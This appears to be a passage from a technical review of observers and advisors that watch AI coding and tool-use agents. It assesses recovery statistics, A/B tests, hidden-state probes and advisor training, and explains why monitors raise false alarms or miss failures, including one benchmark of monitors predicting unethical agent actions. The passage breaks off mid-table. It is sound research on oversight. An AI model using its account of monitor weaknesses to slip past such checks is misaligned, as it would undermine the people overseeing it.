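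Stale messages might also do harm. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine agents handle reports that arrive while they are working. The reports came from subagents, which carry out parts of a task for the main agent, so the results apply to observers only by analogy. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has negotiated and saved a better agreement, which it should leave alone. On tasks with outdated reports like this one, the agents averaged 40.2 out of 100 for how they responded and what resulted. They averaged 8.6 when a report they had already dealt with arrived again, although some of the low scores came from runs that ended before the report arrived.

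All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one by one during the work (26.0% on average) than when all the reports arrived together (29.7%). An observer's reminder is shorter than a subagent's report and usually easier to act on, so the drop may well be smaller. A harness could reduce it further by stating which step a reminder refers to, or by discarding the reminder if the agent has since changed course. Nanda and colleagues don't describe such a check.

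### What the recovery rate can show

Wink intervened in 10,554 of the trajectories that Nanda and colleagues collected for their analysis. The LLM judge described earlier used the fifteen steps after the intervention to classify whether each trajectory had recovered, and the table gives the share classified as recovered.

| Misbehaviour | Recovered after a single intervention | Recovered in runs with several interventions |
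|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 908 of 963 (94.29%) | 1,781 of 2,414 (73.78%) |
| Tool-call failures | 2,386 of 2,604 (91.63%) | 1,346 of 1,531 (87.92%) |
| Specification drift | 1,429 of 1,627 (87.83%) | 1,111 of 1,415 (78.52%) |
| All | 4,723 of 5,194 (90.93%) | 4,238 of 5,360 (79.07%) |

The headline rate of 90.93% covers only the runs with a single intervention, which are slightly less than half of the total. Dividing the runs this way also inflates the rate. If an agent kept misbehaving after the first reminder, the observer would probably intervene again, and the run would be counted among those with several interventions. The single-intervention runs are therefore partly selected for having gone well. Across both groups, the rate is 84.9%.

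The judge, like other LLM judges, makes mistakes too. Nanda and colleagues checked tens of its verdicts by hand and found a precision of 85.71%. If that held for all 4,723 recoveries in the first column, about 4,050 would be real, or 78% of the runs. The true rate could be higher, because the judge was told to answer "not recovered" when the evidence was insufficient and may have missed some recoveries. The precision is also uncertain because so few verdicts were checked. It matches six in seven, and if it came from, say, 30 correct verdicts out of 35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 94%.

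Every one of these runs received a reminder, so even a perfect judge couldn't show that the reminders caused the recoveries. If 85 of every 100 agents would have corrected themselves anyway, a 91% recovery rate would mean that the observer helped about six more recover, and if 91 would have done so, it helped none. Estimating the observer's effect requires similar runs without reminders.

Nanda and colleagues also read a random selection of trajectories to see why agents did or didn't recover. Agents that recovered most often did so by escaping a loop (39%) or returning to the original task with an updated plan (26%). Of those that didn't recover, 37% had ignored the guidance, 22% had ended the task too early, and 19% had failed because of the editor or the tools, which no reminder to the agent could have fixed. The main obstacle was therefore getting the agent to act on the message, but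 we can't tell from these runs whether agents ignored it because it was late, wrong or easy to overlook.

### The experiments with a control group

For 15 days, Nanda and colleagues split production traffic in half and turned Wink on for only one half. With this much traffic, both halves should have a similar mix of developers, tasks and self-correcting agents, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the observer.

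| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's execution time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These effects are real but small. The first is a relative change, with failures falling from 5.29% of tool calls to 5.07%, or about two fewer per thousand. The averages include sessions where Wink did not intervene, so the effect where it did must be larger. If it intervened in about 30% of sessions, and those used a typical number of tokens, the token saving in them would be about 18%. Nanda and colleagues don't say whether the token count includes the observer's own calls, which could cancel much of the saving.

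Execution time, in the last row of the table, is the most direct measure there of whether the observer slows the agent. It fell by 4.3% with Wink, which could be chance. Assuming a standard two-sided test, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −9.0% to +0.4%, so a noticeable slowdown is unlikely.

In a separate experiment, the observer checked for misbehaviour every five steps in a random subset of trajectories but never told the agent what it found. It detected misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 inspections, compared with 15.14% of 4,168 inspections when it also gave guidance. This reduction of about a fifth is stronger evidence that the guidance works than the recovery rate is. Nanda and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.00003, but this treats every inspection as independent. The inspections came from only 711 and 759 trajectories in the two groups, and an agent that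 misbehaves at one inspection is more likely to be misbehaving at the next, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The same system also both gave the guidance and measured its effect.

Neither the recovery rate nor the A/B test measures whether the finished code was correct, whether reviewers accepted it, or whether it caused bugs later. Nanda and colleagues used developers' dislikes to build their taxonomy, but don't report whether Wink reduced them. This makes the other results somewhat ambiguous. A session can use fewer tokens because the agent worked efficiently or because it gave up early, and engineers can step in less often because there was less to correct or because they missed an error. The favourable explanations seem more likely because failed tool calls also fell, but confirming them would require a measure of code quality.

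### Periodic advice on tasks with a known answer

A benchmark can supply the missing measure, because its tests show whether a fix works. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compares its observer, LivePlan, with a single stand-in for both Wink and a similar system, because neither had code the researchers could run. In the stand-in, a strong model reads the trajectory every five steps and gives advice. LivePlan checks every proposed step with simple rules, which takes a few milliseconds, and calls a model only when a rule detects a problem. It can also hold back an action. The table gives the share of issues resolved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks.

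| Agent's model | No observer | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Periodic advice helped all three agents, though the strongest gained only two points. Across the three, it produced 99 recoveries and 44 disruptions, compared with 92 recoveries and 11 disruptions for LivePlan. Some of these changes come from variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues kept only the issues on which two runs without an observer gave the same result, the gains from periodic advice shrank to 4.1, 9.4 and 1.3 points.

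Consulting an advisor at fixed intervals can cause trouble even when the agent waits for the advice. At step 10 of one failed run, the agent opened the code that contained the bug. The advisor inspected the trajectory at that moment, wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug, and told it to keep exploring. The schedule left this mistake uncorrected for five steps while the agent explored. At step 15, the advisor suggested a fix, but the agent had already decided to stop, and it submitted its work with the bug still there.

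These results are weaker evidence about Wink itself. The stand-in used a much stronger model than the agent in two of the three pairs. It also gave advice in nearly every run and replied before the agent's next step. Wink gives no advice when it detects no misbehaviour, and its replies may arrive several steps late. No published experiment with Wink has measured how much finished work is lost because of the delay.

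### The Cognitive Companion

Another way to save time is to use numbers that the agent's model computes anyway. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes two versions of a monitor for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. In one version, after every second step, the same model reads the last three steps and labels the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it detects a problem, it also writes short guidance, which the harness inserts into the agent's context.

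The other version is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. The probe averages the hidden states at layer 28 (of 42) over the last ten tokens, which gives a list φ of 2,560 numbers, and computes

P(degraded) = σ(w · φ + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. "Degraded" covers looping, drifting and stuck. If the probability exceeds 0.55, the companion intervenes. The probe is only a critic, so a separate component has to supply the guidance.

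The version that asks a language model took up about 11% of the total running time. Khan and Khan call the design parallel, but they calculate this overhead by adding the companion's time to the agent's, as if one ran after the other. The probe had no measurable overhead, because the model produces the hidden states while writing its answer and the probe's calculation is tiny. Only someone who runs the model can use such a probe, because companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal its hidden states.

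It is much less clear whether either version helps. The first test used the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which can lead a model to repeat itself. With the language-model companion, the overlap in wording between consecutive steps fell by 52%. The main test covered six tasks, with three runs per task for each version and for the agent alone. The next table gives the change in quality as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

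| Task | Language-model companion | Probe companion |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Designing a start-up | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nature of consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The language-model companion made no difference on average, and the drop in repetition did not carry over to the six tasks. The probe's average looks better but depends heavily on the liar paradox, without which it would be +0.16. With three runs per condition, values of this size can easily arise by chance. Gemma also graded its own work. Khan and Khan found that quality was sometimes better than the agent's alone even when the companion never intervened. They suggest a "presence effect", but noise is a simpler explanation.

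Khan and Khan's figures for individual tasks don't support their conclusion that companions help on tasks prone to loops or drift and do nothing or cause harm on structured tasks such as choosing a database. Both companions did badly on the ship of Theseus, a puzzle chosen because it is prone to loops, and both did well on algorithm design, a structured task. The probe's average over the two structured tasks is +0.37, not the 0.00 they report.

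The companion also failed to improve quality on any of the three tasks with two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, though it intervened about once per run. Such small models may be unable to act on guidance, as Khan and Khan suggest. Or the measure of quality may have been too crude to detect an improvement, since in these tests they judged quality mainly by the length and completeness of the answer.

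The probe was trained on very little data. Its best AUROC, 0.84, comes from 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. That figure is also the highest from the four layers tested, so it is somewhat optimistic. The labels came from the language-model companion, so the probe was trained to reproduce the companion's judgements, including its mistakes. When Khan and Khan collected examples again for the six-task test, only 3 of 32 were degraded, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC.

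## Can an observer be trained to give useful advice?

Khan and Khan's probe learned to reproduce another model's labels, including the wrong ones. An observer can instead learn from how well agents do after it advises them. Training can make it more likely to give the kinds of advice that are followed by better results.

Developers often can't train the agent itself, because companies usually sell access to their best models through an API, which takes in text and returns text but doesn't let customers change the weights. Customers can change the prompt, but a fixed prompt gives every task the same instructions. A small open model can write different advice for each task, and training it requires nothing from the large model except its replies.

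### Rewarding advice for what the agent achieves

*Matryoshka Pilot* (2024) was an early system of this kind, in which a small model learned to guide a larger one over several turns. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, simplified the training. Their method, Advisor Models, repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several alternative pieces of advice.
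2. The fixed model attempts the task once with each.
3. A reward function scores every attempt.
4. An update makes the advisor more likely to write the advice that led to above-average scores.

The update uses an algorithm called GRPO. If the attempts at one task score R₁, …, Rₙ, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The update raises the probability of advice with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of advice with a negative one. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the advisor learns nothing. For their coding task, Asawa and colleagues therefore removed training issues that the agent had failed to solve in five attempts.

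In that task, an agent fixed issues in a Python library, and the advisor read its latest actions and gave new advice every five steps. The reward was 0 if the agent didn't resolve the issue and 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40 if it did, so a fix in 14 steps scored 0.83 and one in 19 steps scored 0.76.

| Task and fixed model | No advisor | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini (accuracy) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
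| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (similarity to reference) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Coding, Gemini 2.5 Flash (issues resolved) | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Coding, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average steps) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The untrained advisors did harm on two of the three tasks. In coding, the untrained advisor made the agent faster but less successful. Training restored the agent's success rate and kept most of the speed gain. Training also made the advice more concrete. Given a bug report about a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a long plan and guessed at the fix, while the trained one told the agent to search the code for that word.

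Only the coding task involved an observer that followed an agent's work. In the tax task the advisor read a single draft answer, and in the translation task it read only the question. The coding test covered only 49 issues, all from one library.

Asawa and colleagues estimated that training with a frontier model on 200 examples would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars, so they trained advisors with cheaper models and then gave them to stronger ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy on taxes rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on only 25 test problems. Gemini 3 Pro's average steps fell by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, with no loss of success. The 24.6% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The coding advisor also reduced steps for a model from another company, GPT-5, from 8.1 to 7.1.

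An advisor can only help if it learns something the agent hasn't already learned. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, training an advisor produced no significant gain. On translation, where GPT-5 was already close to a human expert, a trained advisor improved its score by only 1.6 points. When the agent's weights are available, training the agent directly works better than training an advisor. On the translation task, direct training raised an open model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while a trained advisor raised it to 39.0, which is about 70% of the gain from direct training.

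### One reward for many pieces of advice

A coding run of 40 steps can include eight pieces of advice but earns only one reward. GRPO gives all eight the same advantage, even if the run succeeded only because of the seventh. Over many runs, these errors in credit should average out, because useless advice will appear in failures as well as successes. But the advisor needs more runs to learn from such a noisy signal, and each run takes many calls to a paid model.

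*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) examines the same problem in training agents that use tools, where a program checks only the final state after a long chain of calls. Concentrating the reward on steps that a heuristic judged important worked worse than spreading it evenly, so misjudging which steps matter can be worse than not singling any out.

Trying the alternatives is more reliable. Asawa and colleagues considered testing each piece of advice with several attempts, but found the extra calls too expensive. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains an advisor on how the agent's run turns out when it continues from the point where it received advice. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), Liu, Jiao and colleagues copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and, from each, ran every permitted type of action: asking the user, searching, making a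 reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then trained a small controller on the 3,115 graded outcomes, which improved agents of three sizes on average.

Each grade measures the effect of one intervention, after which the agent continues alone, so the grades can't measure the effect of repeated interventions. Liu and colleagues have the controller give up control for the rest of the run once it proposes the same type of action three times in a row. The method also requires an environment that can be copied, which excludes most live services.

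### AdviSD

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gets information about individual decisions with fewer resources. A separate model reads the finished run and proposes what the advisor should have done differently. AdviSD then selects which corrections the advisor learns from.

The advisor is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fixed agents are Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each response from the agent, the advisor reads the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and its own earlier advice. It then writes new advice or abstains with a fixed phrase. The harness adds any advice to a copy of the latest user message, under a heading labeling it optional, and discards the copy after that response.

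During training, a reflector (also Gemini 3.7 Flash) reviews each run that earned less than full marks. It reads the agent's responses, the tool results and the outcomes of the benchmark's checks, and flags up to five decisions where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary. Its corrections may rely only on information the advisor had at the time.

A sensible correction can still make no difference. Suppose an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. After the booking fails, the reflector may propose telling the agent to look up the identifier, and may also propose more detailed advice about the search. Only the first addresses the failure. Learning the second can still change the advisor's advice elsewhere, for better or worse, because the advisor uses the same weights for every decision.

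AdviSD tries to keep only the corrections to advice that affected the agent. Let y₁, …, y_T be the tokens of the agent's recorded response, that is, the words and parts of words that make it up. The advisor calculates how probable it finds each token, first with the original advice in the context and then without it. The score is the average difference:

c = (1/T) × Σₜ [log P(yₜ | history, advice, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | history, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

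If the advice raises the probability of every token from 0.4 to 0.6, c is log 1.5, or 0.405. AdviSD keeps the correction if the absolute value of c exceeds a threshold. In one training run the threshold was 0.412, so AdviSD would not keep this correction.

Before training starts, Agrawal and colleagues score advice taken from unrelated tasks and set the threshold so that only about 5% of it scores higher. When the advisor gives no advice, the two contexts are identical and c is zero. AdviSD therefore keeps every abstention that the reflector flags, so that this part of the training doesn't ignore cases where the advisor should have given advice.

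The method has no access to the agent's probabilities, so it uses those of the advisor, a small model. The score therefore measures how much the advice changed the advisor's prediction of the agent's response, not how much it changed the response itself. If the advice names a tool call that the agent would have made anyway but the advisor couldn't have predicted, the score will still be high.

For each correction that AdviSD keeps, a copy of the advisor acts as a teacher. The teacher receives the correction and the evidence from the run, while the advisor in training receives only its original input. The advisor learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the original advice. This happens alongside GRPO, which still uses every run. The weight on the corrections falls from 0.30 to 0.05 over the first 60 updates. The system needs the reflector and the score only during training.

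### How neutral corrections limit learning

Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the choice of corrections matters. An advisor gives good advice with probability p and poor advice otherwise. In some situations good advice makes success more likely, and in others the choice of advice has no effect on the agent. Any failure can produce a correction from a teacher, which has its own preference between good and poor advice.

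In their example, a failure that advice couldn't have influenced produces a neutral teacher, which gives each option a probability of 0.5. Its log-odds are log(0.5/0.5) = 0. A failure where the choice mattered produces an informative teacher, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and log-odds of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Each correction pulls the advisor's own log-odds, θ = log(p/(1 − p)), towards its teacher's value. If the advisor learns only from corrections, it settles at their average:

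θ* = w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1.386

where w is the share of retained corrections that are neutral once learning has settled. If half are neutral, θ* is 0.693 and the advisor gives good advice 67% of the time. If a fifth are neutral, θ* is 1.109 and the figure is 75%. With none, it would be 80%, the same as the informative teacher.

The share of neutral corrections grows during training because a better advisor prevents more of the failures that good advice can prevent, while other failures continue at the same rate. Suppose advice matters in half of all situations. In those, attempts succeed 90% of the time with good advice and 10% with poor advice. In the other half, attempts fail 50% of the time whatever the advice. If the advisor is at first equally likely to give good or poor advice and learns from every correction, the neutral share starts at 50% and settles at 57%, with good advice given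 64.6% of the time. If AdviSD could keep neutral corrections for training at a quarter of the rate at which it keeps the others, their share would settle at 28% and good advice would rise to 73.0%. Success across all tasks would rise from 55.8% to 59.2%.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this model, keeping neutral corrections less often than informative ones always raises the advisor's eventual success, whether it learns from corrections alone or from corrections and rewards together. Discarding corrections at random does not change the end point if the advisor learns only from corrections. If it also learns from rewards, random discarding can help because it reduces the influence of the corrections relative to the reward.

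The theorem assumes that the teachers' preferences stay fixed and that informative corrections are more likely to be selected. But AdviSD's teacher changes along with the advisor, and a high score does not guarantee that a correction is informative. Under the model, an advisor trained only on rewards would also eventually give good advice almost every time, so there is no reason to expect corrections to work better in the long run. Real training stops much earlier, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the corrections help.

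### What selecting corrections adds

Agrawal and colleagues trained advisors on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, and on EnvScaler, which gives partial credit for tasks in simulated environments. Each result for a trained advisor in the table is the average of three training runs.

| Advisor | BFCL-v3, Gemini | BFCL-v3, Claude | EnvScaler, Gemini | EnvScaler, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
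| Untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Reward only | 61.4 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Reward and all corrections | 62.7 | 59.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Reward and random corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| Reward and low-scoring corrections | 61.1 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

AdviSD beat reward-only training by 4.2 to 6.4 points on BFCL-v3 and by 3.9 to 5.1 on EnvScaler. Without an advisor, the agents scored 57.8 (Gemini) and 54.9 (Claude) on BFCL-v3, so the untrained advisor again lowered scores slightly. Its gains over reward-only training were larger on tasks with a missing tool, missing information or a long context than on ordinary tasks.

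The most informative comparison is with a random control. For each run, Agrawal and colleagues counted how many corrections to advice AdviSD's rule would have kept, then kept the same number at random. AdviSD beat this control by 2.5 to 4.9 points, so most of its advantage over reward-only training depends on which corrections it keeps. Using only the corrections that the rule would reject gave worse results than using none. This fits the theoretical model, although the experiment can't show whether the rejected corrections were neutral. The results are also compatible with the finding that concentrating rewards does harm, because that study only redistributed the final reward, while AdviSD's reflector adds evidence from tool results and checks.

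The advisors trained on BFCL-v3 also helped on four other tool-use benchmarks without retraining. The average score rose from 74.5 to 77.2 with Gemini and from 70.4 to 74.0 with Claude, while reward-only advisors added less than one point. An advisor trained for Gemini also helped Claude, and vice versa, but each agent improved more with an advisor trained for it.

### Learning to abstain

AdviSD's reward doesn't penalise advice, but the advisor learned to give less. In one training run with Claude, it abstained in 23.8% of decisions during the first 20 updates and in 43.5% during the last 100. The reflector may have encouraged this by flagging unnecessary advice. When Agrawal and colleagues removed the extra training on flagged abstentions, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The advisor could abstain in every version, so the experiments don't show how much abstaining itself helps.

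In one example, a user asked the agent to book a flight within a $1,500 budget and was flexible about the travel class. Without the advisor, the agent asked which class the user wanted and never made the booking. With the advisor, it booked an economy seat for $180. The advisor wrote out the complete booking call, but it gave advice before only 6 of the agent's 13 responses. Agrawal and colleagues picked this case from a sample of 16 tasks. The agent completed 13 of the 16 tasks both with and without the advisor, two only with it and one only without it.

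Another way to teach abstention is to charge for advice. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a controller called ARIA, which decides when an inexpensive agent, Gemini 3 Flash, should receive advice from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The controller is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the stage of the work, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the advisor has already spoken. It learns to maximise

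G = Y − κN

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the price of each. The trained controllers asked for advice in only four to nine of the 24 situations.

On 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18.0% of runs alone and 48.0% with ARIA, which consulted the advisor an average of 2.78 times per run. The success rate was 28.0% when the agent consulted at random about as often, and 34.0% when it consulted at every opportunity, up to the same limit of four. ARIA made more than half of its consultations just before the agent submitted its work, and the agent that consulted at every opportunity had probably reached the limit by then.

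When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the agent that always consulted succeeded 54.7% of the time, a higher rate than with ARIA, but it used nearly twice as many consultations. On these tasks, then, abstaining mainly saved money. On a customer-service benchmark, however, raising the limit lowered the success rate.

Letting the agent's own system decide when to consult the advisor worked less well. On the coding tasks, it did so an average of only 0.41 times per run, usually late, and succeeded 29.3% of the time. Asawa and colleagues also found that frontier models rarely asked for advice when they could.

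### Advice as a form with fixed choices

The advisors in AdviSD and Advisor Models write free text. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains an advisor to fill in a form in which most fields have a fixed list of choices. For a shopping task, the completed form might specify a strategy of searching briefly and buying quickly, low effort, and the colour green and size xx-large as required options. Ordinary code turns the form into sentences and adds them to the agent's prompt.

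The choices on the form come from the agent's failures. A strong model describes what went wrong in each failed training task, and Koyluoglu groups these descriptions into a few general strategies and a longer list of specific directives. The agent then attempts every training task with every strategy, and the best-scoring strategy for each task usually becomes the correct answer for the form's strategy field. On WebShop and ExpertLongBench, two of the four benchmarks Koyluoglu used, the correct answer in a tie is the default of changing nothing. A teacher model, given the grades and the agent's traces, fills in the fields that need judgement, such as the directives. The advisor then learns to predict the completed form from the task alone.

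| Benchmark | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance, financial research (criteria met) | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| WebShop, online shopping (score) | 54.6 | 63.4 |
| BIRD, database queries (accuracy) | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| ExpertLongBench, expert reports (checklist items covered) | 49.7% | 54.5% |

On FrontierFinance, advice raised the cost per query from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's high-effort setting cost $1.81 and met 56.0% of the criteria. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.6-point difference between advice and high effort could easily be chance. Koyluoglu also works for Samaya, which makes the agent, and helped write the benchmark.

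A fixed list makes part of the credit problem easier, because the agent can try all four strategies on a finance question but couldn't try every sentence an advisor might write. The lists also keep answers out of the training data. The teacher is given the correct answer, but it can only pick from general directives that contain no names, dates or values. Because the fields are separate, researchers can remove one and measure the effect. When Koyluoglu removed the directives from the teacher's advice on FrontierFinance, the share of essential criteria met fell from 69.3% to 62.6%, about the same as with no advice (63.0%). So the field that matters most there is one that a model fills in by judgement, much as AdviSD's reflector does.

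General directives, such as to inspect all the option buttons, did not help the small agent used for WebShop. Telling it which buttons to click, such as "xx-large", raised the validation score by 8.9 points. The advisor copies these labels from the user's request, which a simple rule could also do. On the test set, the labels alone raised the rate of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 19.4%, and adding the learned fields raised it to 23.2%.

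The advisor can't pass on a fact that it never sees or that the form has no field for. For BIRD, the most useful advice would name the right tables and columns, but the advisor doesn't see the structure of the database. Rerunning each question with the best strategy for it added 11.3 points, while the trained advisor added 3.1. A longer list of directives would probably not close this gap. In 94% of the remaining failures that Koyluoglu inspected, an existing directive addressed the cause, but the advisor hadn't chosen it or the agent hadn't applied it properly.

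The advisor also fills in the form once, before the agent starts, so it can't respond to anything that happens during the run. In AdviSD's flight example, the agent looked up airport codes and fares, and the advice then gave the codes and recommended economy. An advisor that filled in a form at the start could have told the agent to stay within the budget, but it couldn't have used those results. Koyluoglu suggests letting the advisor revise its advice after intermediate results, such as an error message or an empty reply from a database.

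## How do observers misread agents and overweight noisy evidence?

An observer must infer from a trajectory whether the agent needs help. At most steps the agent doesn't, and that alone can make most of the observer's alarms false. Observers also err by trusting weak evidence too much or counting the same evidence several times. In one published case, an observer had no way to register that an agent had recovered.

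### Why most alarms can be false

A critic's precision falls when failures are rare, as the earlier example of 100 runs showed, and the same applies to single steps. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps need help, and an observer catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 steps, it flags 45 of the 50 that need help and 95 of the 950 that don't, so only 32% of its alarms are right. If p is the share of steps that need help, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

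precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Better recall would hardly help, because an observer that caught all 50 bad steps would still have a precision of only 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 49%, and for nine in ten alarms to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and finds that false alarms are the main limit on its performance.

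An observer that checks every step also has many chances to be wrong in a single run. Over 40 steps in which nothing goes wrong, this one would raise four false alarms on average. If its mistakes were independent, fewer than 2% of such runs would have no false alarms.

Detectors often look more reliable in tests than they would be in ordinary use, because test sets contain far more failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that measures how much a run's hidden states, text and tool errors differ from those of successful runs. They set its threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate and tested it on a set where 87% of the runs had failed. Of the runs it flagged, 98% had failed. They calculate that this share would drop to 25% if 5% of all runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

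An observer that can't distinguish failures from successes can also look accurate on a test set made up mostly of failures. On a larger set, where about 90% of runs had failed, a Mistral model acting as a judge labeled 99% of runs failures, so it was right about 90% of the time. But when Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability the judge gave to its verdict, the AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance.

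A monitor that flags every run can score well even on a balanced test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from a run's early steps that it will end in an unethical action. Half of the runs end this way. The benchmark uses F1, which combines precision and recall. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, exactly what a monitor would get by flagging every run. The larger Qwen3-4B averaged 0.510. If only 5% of runs ended badly, flagging every run would score 0.095.

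Engineers can limit false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the observer may then stop giving alarms at all. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a warning system that sorts unfinished runs into a few risk levels. With false alarms limited to 10%, 25 of 48 trained versions raised no alert on any test run. In those versions, successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting only at that level would still have exceeded the limit.

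### How much weight does one reading deserve?

An observer usually has some estimate of how the agent is doing before it reads the next tool result. The Kalman filter, mentioned earlier, provides a rule for combining the two. Suppose the observer keeps a score for how far the agent is off track. Let P be the variance of that score (its average squared error) and R the variance of the noise in a new reading. The filter gives the reading a weight of

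K = P / (P + R)

and moves the estimate by K times the difference between the reading and the old estimate. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, point out that the smaller the assumed noise, the more the filter trusts the reading.

If P is 1 and R is 4, the weight is 0.2. A reading that is off by 3 then moves a correct estimate by 0.6. But if the observer wrongly assumes the noise R is only 0.25, it uses a weight of 0.8, and the same reading moves the estimate by 2.4.

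This overconfidence does harm on average, too. For any weight w, *One-dimensional Kalman Gain Derivation* gives the variance of the new estimate as

(1 − w)²P + w²R

Giving the reading a weight of 0.2 lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8, but a weight of 0.8 raises it to 2.6. With any weight above 0.4, the observer would do better to ignore the reading. An observer that uses 0.8 won't see the mistake in its own calculation, which uses the wrong noise figure and gives a variance of 0.2.

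A language model's assessment also changes by some amount when it reads an error message, even though it doesn't calculate a weight. For coding agents, errors are noisy evidence of trouble. A careful agent may write a test that it expects to fail, to reproduce a bug before fixing it. An observer that treats every failed test as a strong sign that the agent is stuck gives noisy evidence too much weight, like the filter with the weight of 0.8.

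A clue can also be noisier in one setting than in another. Naagarajan and Streif found that failing runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks (an AUROC of 0.740 for length alone) but slightly shorter on retail tasks (0.456). A detector based on the agent's text reached 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. An engineer who tested the detector only with GPT-4o as the customer would trust it far too much with the open model.

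### Counting the same evidence twice

A second alarm should increase confidence only if it adds information. In the first example, an alarm is nine times as likely at a step that needs help as at one that doesn't, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the agent needs help by nine. The odds start at 1 to 19, and the probability rises as follows.

| Alarms about the same problem | If each is independent | If all come from one error message |
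|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 32% |

An observer can easily raise several alarms from the same evidence by accident. If it runs after every step and reads the last five steps, it will read each error message five times. If it reads the full trajectory, it will reread the message at every later step. The trajectory may also include the observer's own warnings, which it can mistake for new evidence. A panel of judges can average out individual mistakes in reading a message, but a misleading message will mislead all of them.

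The Kalman filter has the same weakness, since it assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. If the observer feeds the same reading into the filter n times, the total weight becomes

nP / (nP + R)

With P = 1 and R = 4, the weight is 0.2 after one reading, 0.56 after five and 0.8 after sixteen. So an observer that correctly assumes a noise of 4 but counts one error message sixteen times is as overconfident as the observer that assumed a noise of 0.25.

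### A frustration score with no way to recover

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested an observer that modelled a coding agent's emotions. For each action, the observer read the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result. Eight fixed rules converted these into changes in 18 emotions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If frustration reached 0.7, an alarm recommended a pause. Modgil designed the emotional model to respond as a person would and deliberately did not tune it to agents' behaviour.

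The test used recordings of five runs, so the alarms could not affect the agent. The frustration alarm behaved as follows, with actions counted from zero.

| Actions in run | Frustration first exceeds 0.7 | Share of actions with the alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Action 12 | 79.7% |
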